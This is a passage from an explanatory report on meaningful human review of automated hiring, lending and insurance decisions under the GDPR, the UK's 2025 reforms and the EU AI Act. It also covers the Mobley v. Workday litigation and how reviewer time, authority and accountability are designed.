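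In another, less convincing example, the ICO accepts that there is meaningful human involvement when a clocking-in system flags an employee who is often late and a manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The manager's involvement would be meaningful if they could discover that the clock was faulty or that the employee had permission to arrive later. A manager who sees only a count of late arrivals can add little to it.

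In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber and the ride-hailing company Ola to disclose personal data and meaningful information about certain automated decision-making systems, according to *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org. Six Uber drivers had wanted to know how the company's systems affected their work, including passenger matching, prices and ratings. In a related Dutch case, four drivers challenged the deactivation of their accounts after Uber's systems had flagged suspected fraud.

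Under the ICO's criteria, a company in that position would have to show who examined the fraud flag, what else that person saw and whether they could have left the account open. Drivers cannot see any of this. The GDPR requires the company to be able to show that it complies, so it should keep a record of what the reviewer did.

The following questions apply these criteria to a real process. The best way to answer them is to watch cases go through it, because a written procedure may describe a review that staff no longer carry out.

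1. Which outcomes reach people without anyone opening the file?
2. Does the reviewer act before the outcome takes effect?
3. What does the reviewer see apart from the score, label or summary, and do they read it?
4. Can the reviewer decide otherwise without asking a superior or missing a target?
5. Does the reviewer know what kinds of mistake the system makes?
6. How often does the outcome differ from the system's recommendation, and why?
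7. If another company produced the score, how often does the outcome follow it?
8. What record shows the reviewer's own reasons?

Reviewers who rarely disagree with the system may still be checking its decisions properly, since the system may usually be right. The only way to find out is to test them on cases the system is known to have got wrong. The table applies the questions to the four systems.

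| Outcome | Likely position under Article 22 | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Employer rejects an unopened application | Solely automated | A recruiter assesses the file before the rejection goes out |
| Employer rejects an applicant after reading the file | Human decision | The recruiter merely follows the ranking |
| Lender refuses a score below 570 | Probably solely automated, despite the signature | The officer examines the application and credit file and can grant the loan |
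| Insurer pays a claim without a check | Solely automated, if payment has legal or similarly significant effects | A handler assesses the claim before payment |
| Insurer refuses a claim marked "examine for refusal" | Depends on what the handler reads | Handlers refuse almost every marked claim, so the label may itself be the decision |
| Bank replies to a complaint after reading a summary | Human decision | The system recommends an outcome and the officer adopts it without review |

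### The UK's more permissive rules

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. The new rules apply from 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). The ICO describes the change as one "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy, *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*).

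A UK lender may now refuse loans automatically without relying on contract, legislation or explicit consent, although it still needs a general legal basis for using the data. It must tell applicants about the decision and let them put their case, have a person intervene and contest the outcome. An EU lender has to justify automation before it starts, whereas a UK lender mainly has to deal properly with people who object. The UK approach puts more of the burden on applicants, who must notice that something went wrong and have the time to pursue it.

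Two restrictions remain. An organisation may not base these decisions on "recognised legitimate interests", a list of public-interest purposes that the law approves in advance. It may use sensitive data only with explicit consent, or if a substantial public interest condition applies and the decision is necessary for a contract or is required or authorised by law. The insurer's claims process relies on diagnoses, which are sensitive data, so the insurer would gain little from moving it to the UK.

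The SCHUFA judgment does not bind UK courts, because the CJEU gave it after the UK left the EU. But the ICO also defines a decision broadly enough to include a conclusion that may influence what somebody else does, so a score that a lender buys could count as one.

The ICO's consultation on its draft guidance ran until 29 May 2026, and Hogan Lovells (2026) reported that the final guidance was due in the summer. The ICO's older guidance remains available until then (*Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026). Anyone relying on the draft should check whether a final version has replaced it.

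### The proposed change to Article 22

The European Commission proposed a similar shift for the EU in November 2025, in the GDPR part of its Digital Omnibus. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the proposal would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a provision that lets organisations take such decisions whenever they meet the conditions of Article 22, even if a person could take them instead. That would have helped the employer, whose claim of necessity is weak if recruiters could read the applications.

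EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) noted that the member states' first compromise text apparently left this change out. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation amending Regulations (EU) 2016/1679, (EU) 2018/1724, (EU) 2018/1725* (2026), a note to the member states' ambassadors, records a third compromise text in May. Many delegations had repeatedly complained that the Commission had not assessed the proposal's impact, particularly where changes to the GDPR could affect fundamental rights.

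The position that the member states agreed on 21 October seems to leave Article 22 of the GDPR unchanged. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* describes changes to the GDPR on matters such as pseudonymisation, research and excessive requests for data, but none to Article 22. The summary in Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) does not mention Article 22 either. This evidence is indirect, and the text of the mandate would settle the point.

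The European Parliament could still reopen the issue. Its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR proposals, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, which rates them by their effect on privacy. For now, Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment apply unchanged. An organisation that designs a hiring or lending process around the Commission's proposal is relying on a change that the member states appear to have rejected.

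### The incentive to appoint a nominal reviewer

Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply when a person takes the decision, which gives organisations a reason to put a person in the process whether or not that person can do anything useful. If no one reviews a refusal, the lender needs a legal ground for it, must offer human intervention and must explain the logic. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (Recent Developments in European Consumer Law, 2025) reports that the CJEU has interpreted this last duty as a right to an explanation of how the system used the person's data.

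Suppose the lender has one loan officer sign 200 refusals in an eight-hour day, which leaves under two and a half minutes for each. The lender then tells applicants that a person decided their case, so they have no right under Article 22 to ask for another look. The refusals are the same as before, but the applicants have lost the safeguards. A reviewer like this should not count in law, but an applicant who receives a signed letter would have to suspect that the officer never examined the file, then persuade a regulator or court to look into it.

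Weak review seems to be common. The ICO engaged with more than 30 employers about automated recruitment tools and found that they often relied solely on the tools without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. A draft impact assessment from the ICO (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Neither finding shows that employers appoint nominal reviewers to escape the rules, and some may misjudge how much review the law requires.

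The UK reform probably weakens a lender's incentive to claim that a person made the decision, since a lender that admits to automated refusals no longer needs one of the three special grounds. The lender can still save the cost of the safeguards by making that claim. Dropping the word "solely" from the rule would also reduce the incentive. Ponce Del Castillo (2026) explains in *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe's Digital Safeguards* that the EU's Platform Work Directive, which protects people who work through platforms such as Uber, provides for human oversight and for human review of decisions that automated systems take or support. A platform therefore gains nothing by claiming that its system only made a recommendation.

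From 2 December 2027, the AI Act will close part of the gap for the employer and the lender. Its oversight duty in Article 14 will cover the ranking tool and the credit score even if a nominal reviewer signs every decision, unless the systems are exempt because of their age.

Even where Article 14 applies, it does not require a person to decide each case or give a rejected applicant the right to have someone reconsider the decision. The employer could have well-trained staff overseeing the ranking tool and still reject thousands of people whose applications nobody has read, so those applicants also need the protection of Article 22.

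Article 14 may not help with the other two systems. If the Commission's exclusion for claims management covers the insurer's triage tool, a patient whose claim the handler refuses after a cursory look has to rely on the GDPR and insurance law. The bank's summariser is outside the high-risk category in ordinary use, and a summary without a recommendation is unlikely to be a decision under Article 22. If the summary omits the customer's report of fraud, the customer can still invoke the GDPR's requirement for accurate personal data, but neither Article 14 nor Article 22 obliges the bank to have the officer read the original letter.

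## Assigning responsibility before the system is used

Reviewers can't fix every fault in a system. If a software company trained the employer's ranking tool on hiring records that favoured men, a recruiter can't retrain it, however carefully they read each file. The AI Act therefore divides the duties for a high-risk system between the provider, here the software company, and the deployer, here the employer.

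### What the provider and the deployer each owe

Before launch, the provider must assess the system's risks, prepare the technical documentation, declare that the system complies with the Act and add the CE mark, the label for products that meet EU requirements. For hiring and credit systems, the provider does this assessment without an outside inspector. The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the deployer's duties, which concern the use of the system.

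| Matter | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defines it and writes the instructions | Uses the system according to the instructions |
| Data | Answers for the training and test data | Answers for the input data it controls |
| Human oversight | Builds in the means and describes the measures | Assigns people with the competence, training, authority and support |
| Logs | Makes the system record events automatically | Keeps the logs under its control for at least six months |
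| Faults | Corrects the system | Monitors it, reports risks and suspends use if necessary |
| People concerned | Informs the deployer | Informs workers and their representatives, and the people about whom it decides |

The division of responsibility is unclear when the deployer supplies the examples the system learns from. The employer's tool compares new CVs with records of past hires. The new CVs are input data, so the employer must make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. If the software company fits its model to the hiring records, those records are training data and the company is responsible for their quality, although only the employer knows which managers' choices they reflect. The employer and the company should agree in writing who examines the records before training begins.

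### How a deployer becomes a provider

Under Article 25, an organisation that did not develop a system can still take on all the provider's duties. For example, a recruitment agency becomes the provider if it licenses a high-risk ranking tool and puts its own name on it. The article mentions contracts that allocate the obligations differently, but only for this kind of rebranding. The European Commission's *Article 25* page has the amended text.

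An employer also becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system. For example, if its engineers add a module that predicts how long each applicant will stay and feed the prediction into the ranking, the employer has to assess the combined system because the software company never did. Adjusting a setting should not make the employer the provider if the software company designed it for customers to adjust and covered it in its own assessment.

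An employer can take on a provider's responsibilities without doing any engineering. Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog, says this can happen when an employer uses a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose or creates an agent (a program that carries out a series of steps by itself) to sift CVs. A single use may not be enough, because Article 25 applies to those who "modify the intended purpose" of a system. A recruiter who once pastes 40 CVs into a chatbot and asks for the best five has arguably misused it without modifying anything. That argument is much weaker if the whole department uses a saved prompt, or if an agent reads the applicant database every night.

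The chatbot's maker may itself be the provider if its documents don't rule out use in hiring. If they clearly forbid turning the chatbot into a high-risk system, the maker has no duty to help an employer that does so, and the employer could have to document a model it can't inspect. Otherwise, the maker must hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. An employer should either prohibit recruiters from sifting CVs with general chatbots, and check that they comply, or buy a tool whose maker accepts the role of provider.

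Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, counted 87 separate requirements in Articles 9 to 15 of the Act. They split the text at each verb of obligation, and the exact number depends on this rule. Four AI specialists then classified the requirements. Most demanded processes or documents, and only a minority directly concerned risks specific to AI. An employer that discovers its new role late would have to reconstruct much of this paperwork for a system already in use.

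A provider may depend on other suppliers too. The ranking tool might use one company's CV parser and another's language model. Article 25(4) requires the provider to agree in writing with each supplier on the information, technical access and help it needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, warns that real supply chains are often more complex and changeable than the Act's roles suggest. An employer that buys from a reseller should therefore ask which company can change the model.

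### Who must assess the impact on fundamental rights

Some deployers must also complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. Article 27 requires this of public bodies and private organisations that provide public services, for nearly all Annex III uses. It also applies to any deployer that uses AI to score individuals' credit, or to assess their risk and set their prices for life or health insurance. The European Commission's *Recital 96* page links public services to areas such as education, healthcare, social services and housing.

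A private employer does not need to do a fundamental rights impact assessment just because it uses AI in hiring, even if it ranks 10,000 applicants, but a city council using the same tool does. A private hospital that provides public healthcare might also need one for hiring, because the duty depends on the type of organisation and is not limited to its dealings with patients. The lender needs an assessment for its credit score, unless the system is old enough to be exempt from the Act. The insurer needs one for a pricing model, but not for the claims tool if the Commission's exclusion for claims management covers it.

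The European Commission's *Article 27* page lists parts (a) to (f). For a new version of its score that goes into use in January 2028, the lender might fill them in as follows.

| Part | The lender's entry |
|---|---|
| (a) Process | The system scores applications for personal loans. An officer reads the application, the credit file and the score, then decides. |
| (b) Period and frequency | Every working day for two years; about 28,000 applications a month, of which it refuses about 4,200. |
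| (c) People affected | All applicants, in particular recent immigrants and young adults with short credit histories, and people who share a name with another borrower. |
| (d) Risks of harm | The cut-off of 570 refuses an estimated 90 applicants in every 1,000 who would have repaid. Short histories may lower scores for reasons unrelated to ability to pay. Credit files may confuse two people. |
| (e) Human oversight | Officers may lend below 570 without a superior's consent. The head of lending sets their caseload and can suspend the system. |
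| (f) If the harm occurs | The complaints team corrects the data and has another officer decide again within five working days. The head of lending reviews the cut-off and reports to the board. |

The lender could improve the estimate of 90 in part (d) by lending to a small random sample of applicants just below the cut-off. Part (e) describes the officers' powers, but the officers seldom depart from the score at present. The lender should therefore watch them work before it records their review as a safeguard.

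The lender must send the results to the market surveillance authority on a template and update the assessment when something in it changes. The lender can reuse an earlier assessment of a similar case, including one by the provider. Article 27 does not require the authority's approval before use, so the lender could report a serious risk and still use the system, as long as it meets its other duties.

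*Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* (Lasek-Markey and Hogan, 2025) examines the model with intersectionality in mind, meaning the way disadvantages combine. A score might treat women and immigrants acceptably on average but still penalise immigrant women, so the lender should consider combinations of groups in parts (c) and (d). *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets minimum requirements, which member states' authorities may exceed when public bodies use AI.

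### How the GDPR assessment fits in

The GDPR already requires a data protection impact assessment when processing is likely to create a high risk for people, for example through systematic, extensive profiling that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The private employer therefore needs this assessment for its ranking tool now, although Article 27 of the AI Act will never require it to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. In the data protection assessment, the organisation describes the processing, explains why it is necessary and proportionate, assesses the risks and chooses measures to address them. If a high risk remains, it must consult the data protection authority before it starts processing.

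Both assessments describe the process, the people affected and the risks. A data protection assessment can meet part of Article 27, but the law firm activeMind.legal notes that the deployer must then add the aspects specific to fundamental rights. For the lender, these could include how long it will use the system, how officers oversee it and how refused applicants can complain. A single document with one shared description and two sets of conclusions would avoid contradictions. The deployer must use the provider's instructions in its data protection assessment, so it should get them before signing the contract.

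### Mobley v. Workday

The AI Act regulates software companies directly. US discrimination law was written for employers and employment agencies, and *Mobley v. Workday* is testing whether it also applies to a company that sells them screening software. According to Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*, the case is the first lawsuit to broadly challenge the algorithms behind such software.

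In 2023, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday, which makes human-resources software. According to his allegations, summarised in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024), he had applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that use Workday's platform and was rejected every time. He says he sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected within an hour. He also says that another company rejected him for a job whose requirements matched the contract work he was already doing there, and that some applications included personality tests that disadvantage people with depression or anxiety.

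He relied on the federal laws against discrimination by race, age and disability, and on a California law against aiding discrimination. He alleged that Workday discriminated intentionally and that its practices had a disparate impact, which occurs when an apparently neutral practice disproportionately shuts out a protected group. To prove disparate impact, a plaintiff must show a significant disparity, identify the practice and prove that it caused the disparity.

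Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint on 19 January 2024 because he had not alleged enough to show that Workday was an employment agency. According to the employment-law blog Law and the Workplace (2024), Mobley then added the theories that Workday was an indirect employer or its customers' agent.

Lin found the agency theory plausible on 12 July 2024. The federal laws define an employer to include "any agent of" an employer, and employers can't escape liability by delegating traditional functions such as hiring. Mobley alleged that Workday's customers had delegated the rejection of applicants to its tools. Lin reasoned that the software, as Mobley described it, took part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, and so did more than apply the employers' criteria "in a rote way". On this reasoning, a program that hides applications from people without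 a driving licence because the employer chose that filter would probably not make its maker an agent.

Lin again rejected the employment-agency theory. She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and of aiding discrimination under California law, but allowed the disparate-impact claims to proceed. At that stage a court assumes that the alleged facts are true, so the ruling did not establish that Workday's software discriminates.

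In the same court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (16 May 2025), Lin allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 or over, who could then join the age claim. Workday argued that it made no recommendations. Lin pointed to the company's own description of Candidate Skills Match, a feature that compares a CV with the job posting and rates the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". She added that software can take part in a decision without rejecting anyone automatically. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the test for preliminary certification as a "low bar".

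On 22 June 2026 Lin let most of an amended complaint proceed, including claims under California law by people who live and applied for jobs elsewhere, according to Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026). Lawyers on *The Class Action Weekly Wire* (2026), a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris, explain that the plaintiffs had alleged that the scoring and rejections originated from Workday's operations in California. Lin also kept a claim that the software uses "proxy indicators", such as gaps in employment, which can disadvantage people with disabilities.

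In September the applicants asked the court to certify classes for race, sex, age and disability. They argue that Workday applied common screening logic across employers, so one trial can decide whether it discriminates. An executive order by President Trump turned the federal equal-employment agency away from disparate-impact cases, but private plaintiffs still use the theory, according to a later episode of the Duane Morris podcast.

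Workday opposed the motion on 10 November 2026. It also asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings, in which Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Its arguments address each element of disparate impact:

- **Disparity.** The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained from Workday contain no ages.
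- **Practice.** Two companies built the three disputed features from different data, and each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them.
- **Cause.** The expert gave no opinion on causation. Applicants reported the same rejection or silence from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

The last comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because most applicants for most jobs get a rejection or no reply. The important question is whether older applicants fare worse than equally qualified younger ones when a feature is on, but the missing ages make that hard for either side to establish.

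Lin will hear the motions on 9 March 2027. If she dissolves the collective, its members can still sue individually, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates or whether Workday acted as its customers' agent.

### Fines, complaints and compensation in the EU

Article 99 of the AI Act limits fines for breaches of most provider and deployer duties to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The limit is €60 million for a bank with a turnover of €2 billion, and €15 million for an employer with a turnover of €400 million, because 3% of that is €12 million. The limits are €35 million or 7% for prohibited practices, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities incorrect information. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two figures. The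 2024 text does not list Article 27 among the duties that carry the €15 million limit, so the penalty for skipping the fundamental rights assessment it requires may depend on national law.

Anyone who has grounds to believe that an organisation has broken the AI Act may complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the Act does not entitle the complainant to compensation. A person can also complain to a data protection authority, as OQ did in the SCHUFA case. People can already do this, but authorities cannot enforce the Act's high-risk duties before 2 December 2027.

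Article 82 of the GDPR entitles people to compensation for financial or other harm caused by a breach of the regulation. Rejected applicants may also have a claim under discrimination law. Establishing facts that suggest discrimination can shift the burden of proof to the employer, but those facts are hard to find without access to the ranking of applicants.

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to ease this problem. It would have let courts order providers and deployers to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases required courts to presume that a defendant's fault caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year.

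The revised Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It compensates for injury, damaged property and lost data, so it does not help someone who lost a job or a loan. That person mostly has to sue the employer or lender under the GDPR, discrimination law or ordinary national liability rules, even if the fault lies in the vendor's model.

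### Whether the reviewer takes the blame

The loan officer from the previous section signs 200 refusals a day but did not choose the formula, the cut-off or the caseload. If a refusal turns out to be unlawful, the officer's name is on the letter, and the lender can call it human error. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern the "moral crumple zone" in 2019. She argued that the nearest human operator in an automated system absorbs the blame, protecting the technology and the people behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

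A vendor might emphasise the reviewer's role to defend itself, as Workday did. In ITPro's *'The claims in the suit are false'*, a Workday spokesperson said that customers "maintain full control of their hiring process". That may be true of many customers, but if every vendor holds the recruiter responsible and every employer blames the tool, an applicant may find that nobody takes responsibility for the result.

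Blame also affects how officers review decisions. An officer who grants a loan against the score and is wrong has made a visible personal mistake, while one who follows a wrong score has made the same mistake as the system. Officers who fear discipline will therefore tend to agree with the system, which is the automation bias they are supposed to counteract.

The argument for naming a responsible person is that a fault persists until somebody has the job of fixing it. A committee or a vendor's help desk can pass a complaint on indefinitely. Applicants need someone who can change the outcome, and regulators need someone who can explain how the organisation reached it. The AI Act also requires deployers to assign oversight to particular people.

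Both arguments hold if the organisation assigns responsibility according to the power each party has. Officers can answer for reading the file and giving honest reasons. The head of lending, who sets the cut-off and the caseload, should answer for refusals that result from those choices, and the provider should answer for faults in the model. Naming a senior person can also become a formality. The lender can check by asking whether the head of lending has ever changed or stopped the system, or could do so now without anyone else's consent.

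### What the written allocation must contain

The Act requires a written agreement between a provider and its suppliers, and the GDPR requires a contract between a controller and its processor. Neither covers everything that a deployer needs to settle. For the employer's ranking tool, a complete allocation would answer these questions:

1. **System and purpose.** Which version does it cover, which uses does it allow and forbid, and which company is the provider?
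2. **Changes.** Who may alter the model, the settings or the number of applicants invited, and who checks beforehand whether a change would make the employer the provider?
3. **Information.** When will the software company hand over its instructions, test results, known faults and logs, and how long will it keep providing them after the contract ends?
4. **Group data.** Who lawfully holds the data on age, sex and other characteristics needed to compare results between groups, and who makes the comparison?
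5. **Assessments.** Who writes the impact assessments, signs them and updates them?
6. **Authority to stop.** Which named manager can suspend the tool, who is the deputy, and how will the employer handle applications in the meantime?
7. **Reviewers.** What may recruiters decide alone, how much time do they get per file, and for which errors will the employer not discipline them?
8. **Contact.** Who answers applicants and authorities, who reports incidents, and by when?
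9. **Costs.** Who pays for corrections, fresh reviews and claims?

The employer should finish the document assigning responsibility before the tool ranks its first applicant, and the people named in it should sign it. Because the document binds only its parties, a rejected applicant can still sue the employer, and an authority can still fine the employer for neglecting its own duties, even if the software company has promised to cover the cost of discrimination claims.

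## Giving reviewers the power and time to overrule the system

Naming a recruiter as the ranking tool's overseer means little if the tool doesn't let recruiters change a rank, or if a manager expects them to review 200 files a day. The AI Act therefore regulates both the design of the system, in Article 14, and the choice of the people who oversee it, in Article 26(2). According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply a high-risk system in a form that lets its overseers understand it, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The provider either builds the necessary measures into the system or identifies measures for the deployer to carry out. The deployer must assign overseers who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them.

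Both articles leave a lot open. The five abilities apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and the deployer may organise its own staff and resources as it sees fit. Neither article sets a minimum time per case or a share of cases that a person must read. Two documents fill part of this gap. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), published a non-binding guideline on Article 14, developed from a Spanish pilot scheme for the Act. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with developers and compliance staff at a bank to turn the Act's requirements into 94 checklist items and 488 questions. These are for providers whose recruitment tools use another company's language model. The team has not yet tested whether answering the questions makes a tool better.

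### The five abilities in hiring and lending

To understand a system, a reviewer needs to know what it does badly. The provider should state in its instructions which inputs cause errors and for which groups the results are less reliable. Recruiters need to know that the ranking tool handles foreign qualifications poorly, and loan officers need to know how short credit histories affect the results. The deployer has to train reviewers on these weaknesses. AESIA recommends assessing what staff have learned from the training, and paying special attention to training when the model or its data change.

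The Act requires only that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, but people can be aware of a bias and still have it. AESIA goes further and recommends a "forced error" mode, which the provider builds and the deployer uses before launch and in training. In this mode, the system gives some deliberately wrong outputs, and the deployer sees who notices. In one of AESIA's examples, a system proposes an amount of family aid that does not fit the family's income and needs, and the official has to spot the mistake and enter the right range. The employer could plant a well-qualified nurse near the bottom of the ranking, and the lender could plant a file that contains a stranger's debts. AESIA wants the mode confined to test environments because a planted error in live work could harm a real person. But reviewers who know they are in a test probably read more carefully than usual.

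Scores and ranks are easy to misinterpret. The applicants ranked 499th and 501st may have almost the same score, though only one gets an interview. Punzi and colleagues ask providers whether their instructions explain how to treat such near-ties. A credit officer could make a worse mistake by taking a score below 570 to mean "will default". The lender estimates that 90 of every 150 applicants it refuses would have repaid, so the officer would be wrong about most of them. The lender, which is its own provider, could show the estimated default rate next to the score. AESIA also recommends moving from general information to the particular case, using language that suits the reader, and adding counterfactuals, which state what would have had to be different for the outcome to change. Punzi and colleagues warn that explanations generated by another company's language model may be unreliable.

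To override the system, reviewers need a control on the screen as well as permission. A recruiter should be able to move the 4,000th CV onto the shortlist, and a loan officer should be able to lend at a score of 540. Punzi and colleagues ask whether overseers can change outputs outside a list of predefined exceptions, for example by correcting a parsing error or adjusting a rank. An employer that builds its own ranking model may get little help with this from the software it uses to build it. Narayanan's doctoral thesis, *Designing for Ethical AI* (2025), examined eight tools that automate much of the work of building a prediction model and found few useful options for human intervention. The thesis concerns people who build models, so it is only weak evidence about the screens that recruiters use. AESIA wants the system to record both its own proposal and the person's final action. Without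 both records, nobody can work out later how often reviewers disagreed with the system.

The fifth ability is to interrupt the system through a stop button or similar procedure that halts it "in a safe state". For software that ranks or scores people, a safe state mainly concerns the cases in progress. The employer should hold back all rejection letters while the tool is off, and decide in advance what happens to applications the tool has already ranked, as Punzi and colleagues also ask. The lender needs another way to handle about 28,000 applications a month. AESIA mentions a business continuity plan alongside the off switch. A lender without such a plan will be reluctant to stop the system, because that would also stop lending.

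### Which cases a person reads

Reading 10,000 applications at three minutes each takes 500 hours. Five recruiters would need 100 hours each, or two and a half weeks of full-time work. At €40 an hour, this costs €20,000, or €2 per application. The table compares this with other designs. For the lender, the table uses ten minutes per case because an officer has to compare the application with the credit file.

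| Cases a person reads | Hiring round (hours) | Lending (hours a month) | Who gets no review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every case | 500 | 4,667 | Nobody |
| Refusals only | 475 | 700 | People the system accepts |
| The 10% that look doubtful | 50 | 467 | People about whom the system is confidently wrong |
| A random 5% | 25 | 233 | The other 95% |
| The top 1,000 in the ranking | 50 | Not applicable | Everyone ranked lower |

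Reviewing every case is the only design in which each applicant can benefit from a reviewer's judgement. AESIA usually recommends it for high-risk systems, even when there are many cases, and advises against relying on review after the fact because the harm may be hard to reverse. The main objection is that reviewers may not stay attentive over 500 hours of work. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework from a 2025 research seminar, that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring. An employer under pressure may also keep the rule that somebody opens every file but cut the time for each from three minutes to 20 seconds. It would then pay for 56 hours of work and get very little oversight.

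Reviewing only refusals suits the lender, which refuses 15% of applicants, far better than the employer, which refuses 95% and would save just 25 hours. It focuses reviewers' time on the mistakes that hurt applicants most directly, and the insurer already works this way. However, it can correct only wrongful refusals. Officers may approve some of the 90 good borrowers the system refuses in every 1,000 applicants, but they never see the 40 it approves who will default, some of whom are taking on debts they can't afford. Officers also have no accepted files to compare with, so they may not notice that the system approved someone in almost the same position.

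Sending only doubtful cases to a person uses reviewers' time efficiently if the system can identify those cases. Punzi and colleagues ask whether it can abstain when its confidence is low or when an applicant differs from the people the provider designed it for. Selecting only cases near the threshold misses some errors, because a score far from the threshold can still rest on bad data. If the parser misses a nurse's foreign degree, the tool may rank her 9,000th without reporting low confidence. The employer should therefore also send cases to a reviewer for reasons that don't depend on the score, such as an unusual file layout, an empty qualifications field or a language in which nobody has tested the tool.

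Reviewing a random sample can reveal errors anywhere in the ranking and lets the organisation estimate how common they are, but it does little for people whose cases are not in the sample.

Reading only the top 1,000 saves 450 hours and €18,000. Suppose that a recruiter who read all the files carefully would find 600 applicants worth interviewing, and that the tool places 450 of them in the top 1,000. The recruiter finds those 450 and gives the remaining 50 interviews to weaker candidates. The employer rejects the other 150 strong applicants. Its records don't show the mistake, because every interview slot is full and the recruiter has overruled the tool on hundreds of files, all for applicants it ranked too high.

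The employer can estimate how many strong applicants the tool missed by also reading a random sample of 500 of the 9,000 lower-ranked files, which takes another 25 hours. On these figures, the sample would contain about eight of the 150 strong applicants. Finding eight would suggest that the tool had missed between about 60 and 280 people, a wide range but enough to show that the problem is real. If recruiters read the sample before the letters go out, those eight can still get an interview. To help the others, the employer has to read further down the ranking or fix the tool.

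### Judging before or after seeing the score, alone or in pairs

A recruiter who records a judgement before seeing the score has to read the file, and the employer can compare that judgement with the tool's. The files then need to appear in random order, since a list sorted by rank reveals the tool's judgement. This takes longer because recruiters have to read each file in full, and they can still abandon their own view once they see the score. Showing the score first is faster and may draw attention to something a tired reader would miss. However, the reviewer then tends to look for reasons to agree, and the employer can't tell from the log whether a reviewer agreed after careful thought or out of habit.

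A quicker arrangement is to hide the score for a random tenth of the files that recruiters already read. For the top 1,000 files, that means hiding 100 scores, and the only extra time is spent recording a provisional view. It also gives recruiters practice in deciding without help. Gaube and colleagues warn that people who rely on AI may lose the expertise they need to oversee it. The employer can learn only by testing whether the order changes decisions in a particular office.

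Article 14 requires two people to confirm a result only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, and even there it allows exceptions. An employer or lender may still want a second reviewer. The benefit depends on how independent the two reviewers are and on what happens when they disagree. Suppose each reviewer overrules 60% of the system's wrong recommendations and 5% of its correct ones, and their errors are independent.

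- If either reviewer can overrule the system, they correct 84% of its errors but wrongly overturn almost 10% of its correct recommendations.
- If both must agree to overrule it, they wrongly overturn only 0.25% but correct just 36% of its errors, fewer than one reviewer alone.

In practice, the reviewers' errors are unlikely to be independent if both see the same score, or if the second sees the first one's decision. In the extreme case they miss the same errors, and the employer would spend another 500 hours on second readings that catch nothing new. Each reviewer may also assume the other has checked properly. Punzi and colleagues ask providers how the process handles divergent assessments, and the answer should be in writing before the first disagreement.

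The lender should send a random share of all decisions to a second officer, who sees neither the score nor the first decision until they have made their own. Calling in a second officer only when the first wants to depart from the score would discourage the decisions that make the review worthwhile.

### Caseloads and the freedom to disagree

Deployers often set the caseload first and leave reviewers to fit their reading into it. The officer who signs 200 refusals a day would need more than 33 hours to spend ten minutes on each. An officer with seven hours a day for reading can handle 42, so the lender needs five officers for its 4,200 monthly refusals instead of the one it has now. If it can't afford five, it should openly narrow the review, for example to doubtful refusals, and treat the rest as solely automated under Article 22 of the GDPR. Gaube and colleagues say that productivity targets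 threaten effective oversight when they reward quick acceptance of AI output. Punzi and colleagues list questions under Article 14, but none covers how many minutes a recruiter has per file.

Small differences in effort can have the same effect as a quota. If agreeing takes one click and overriding requires filling in a form with five mandatory fields, a busy officer will agree. The lender could ask for one sentence of reasons in both cases.

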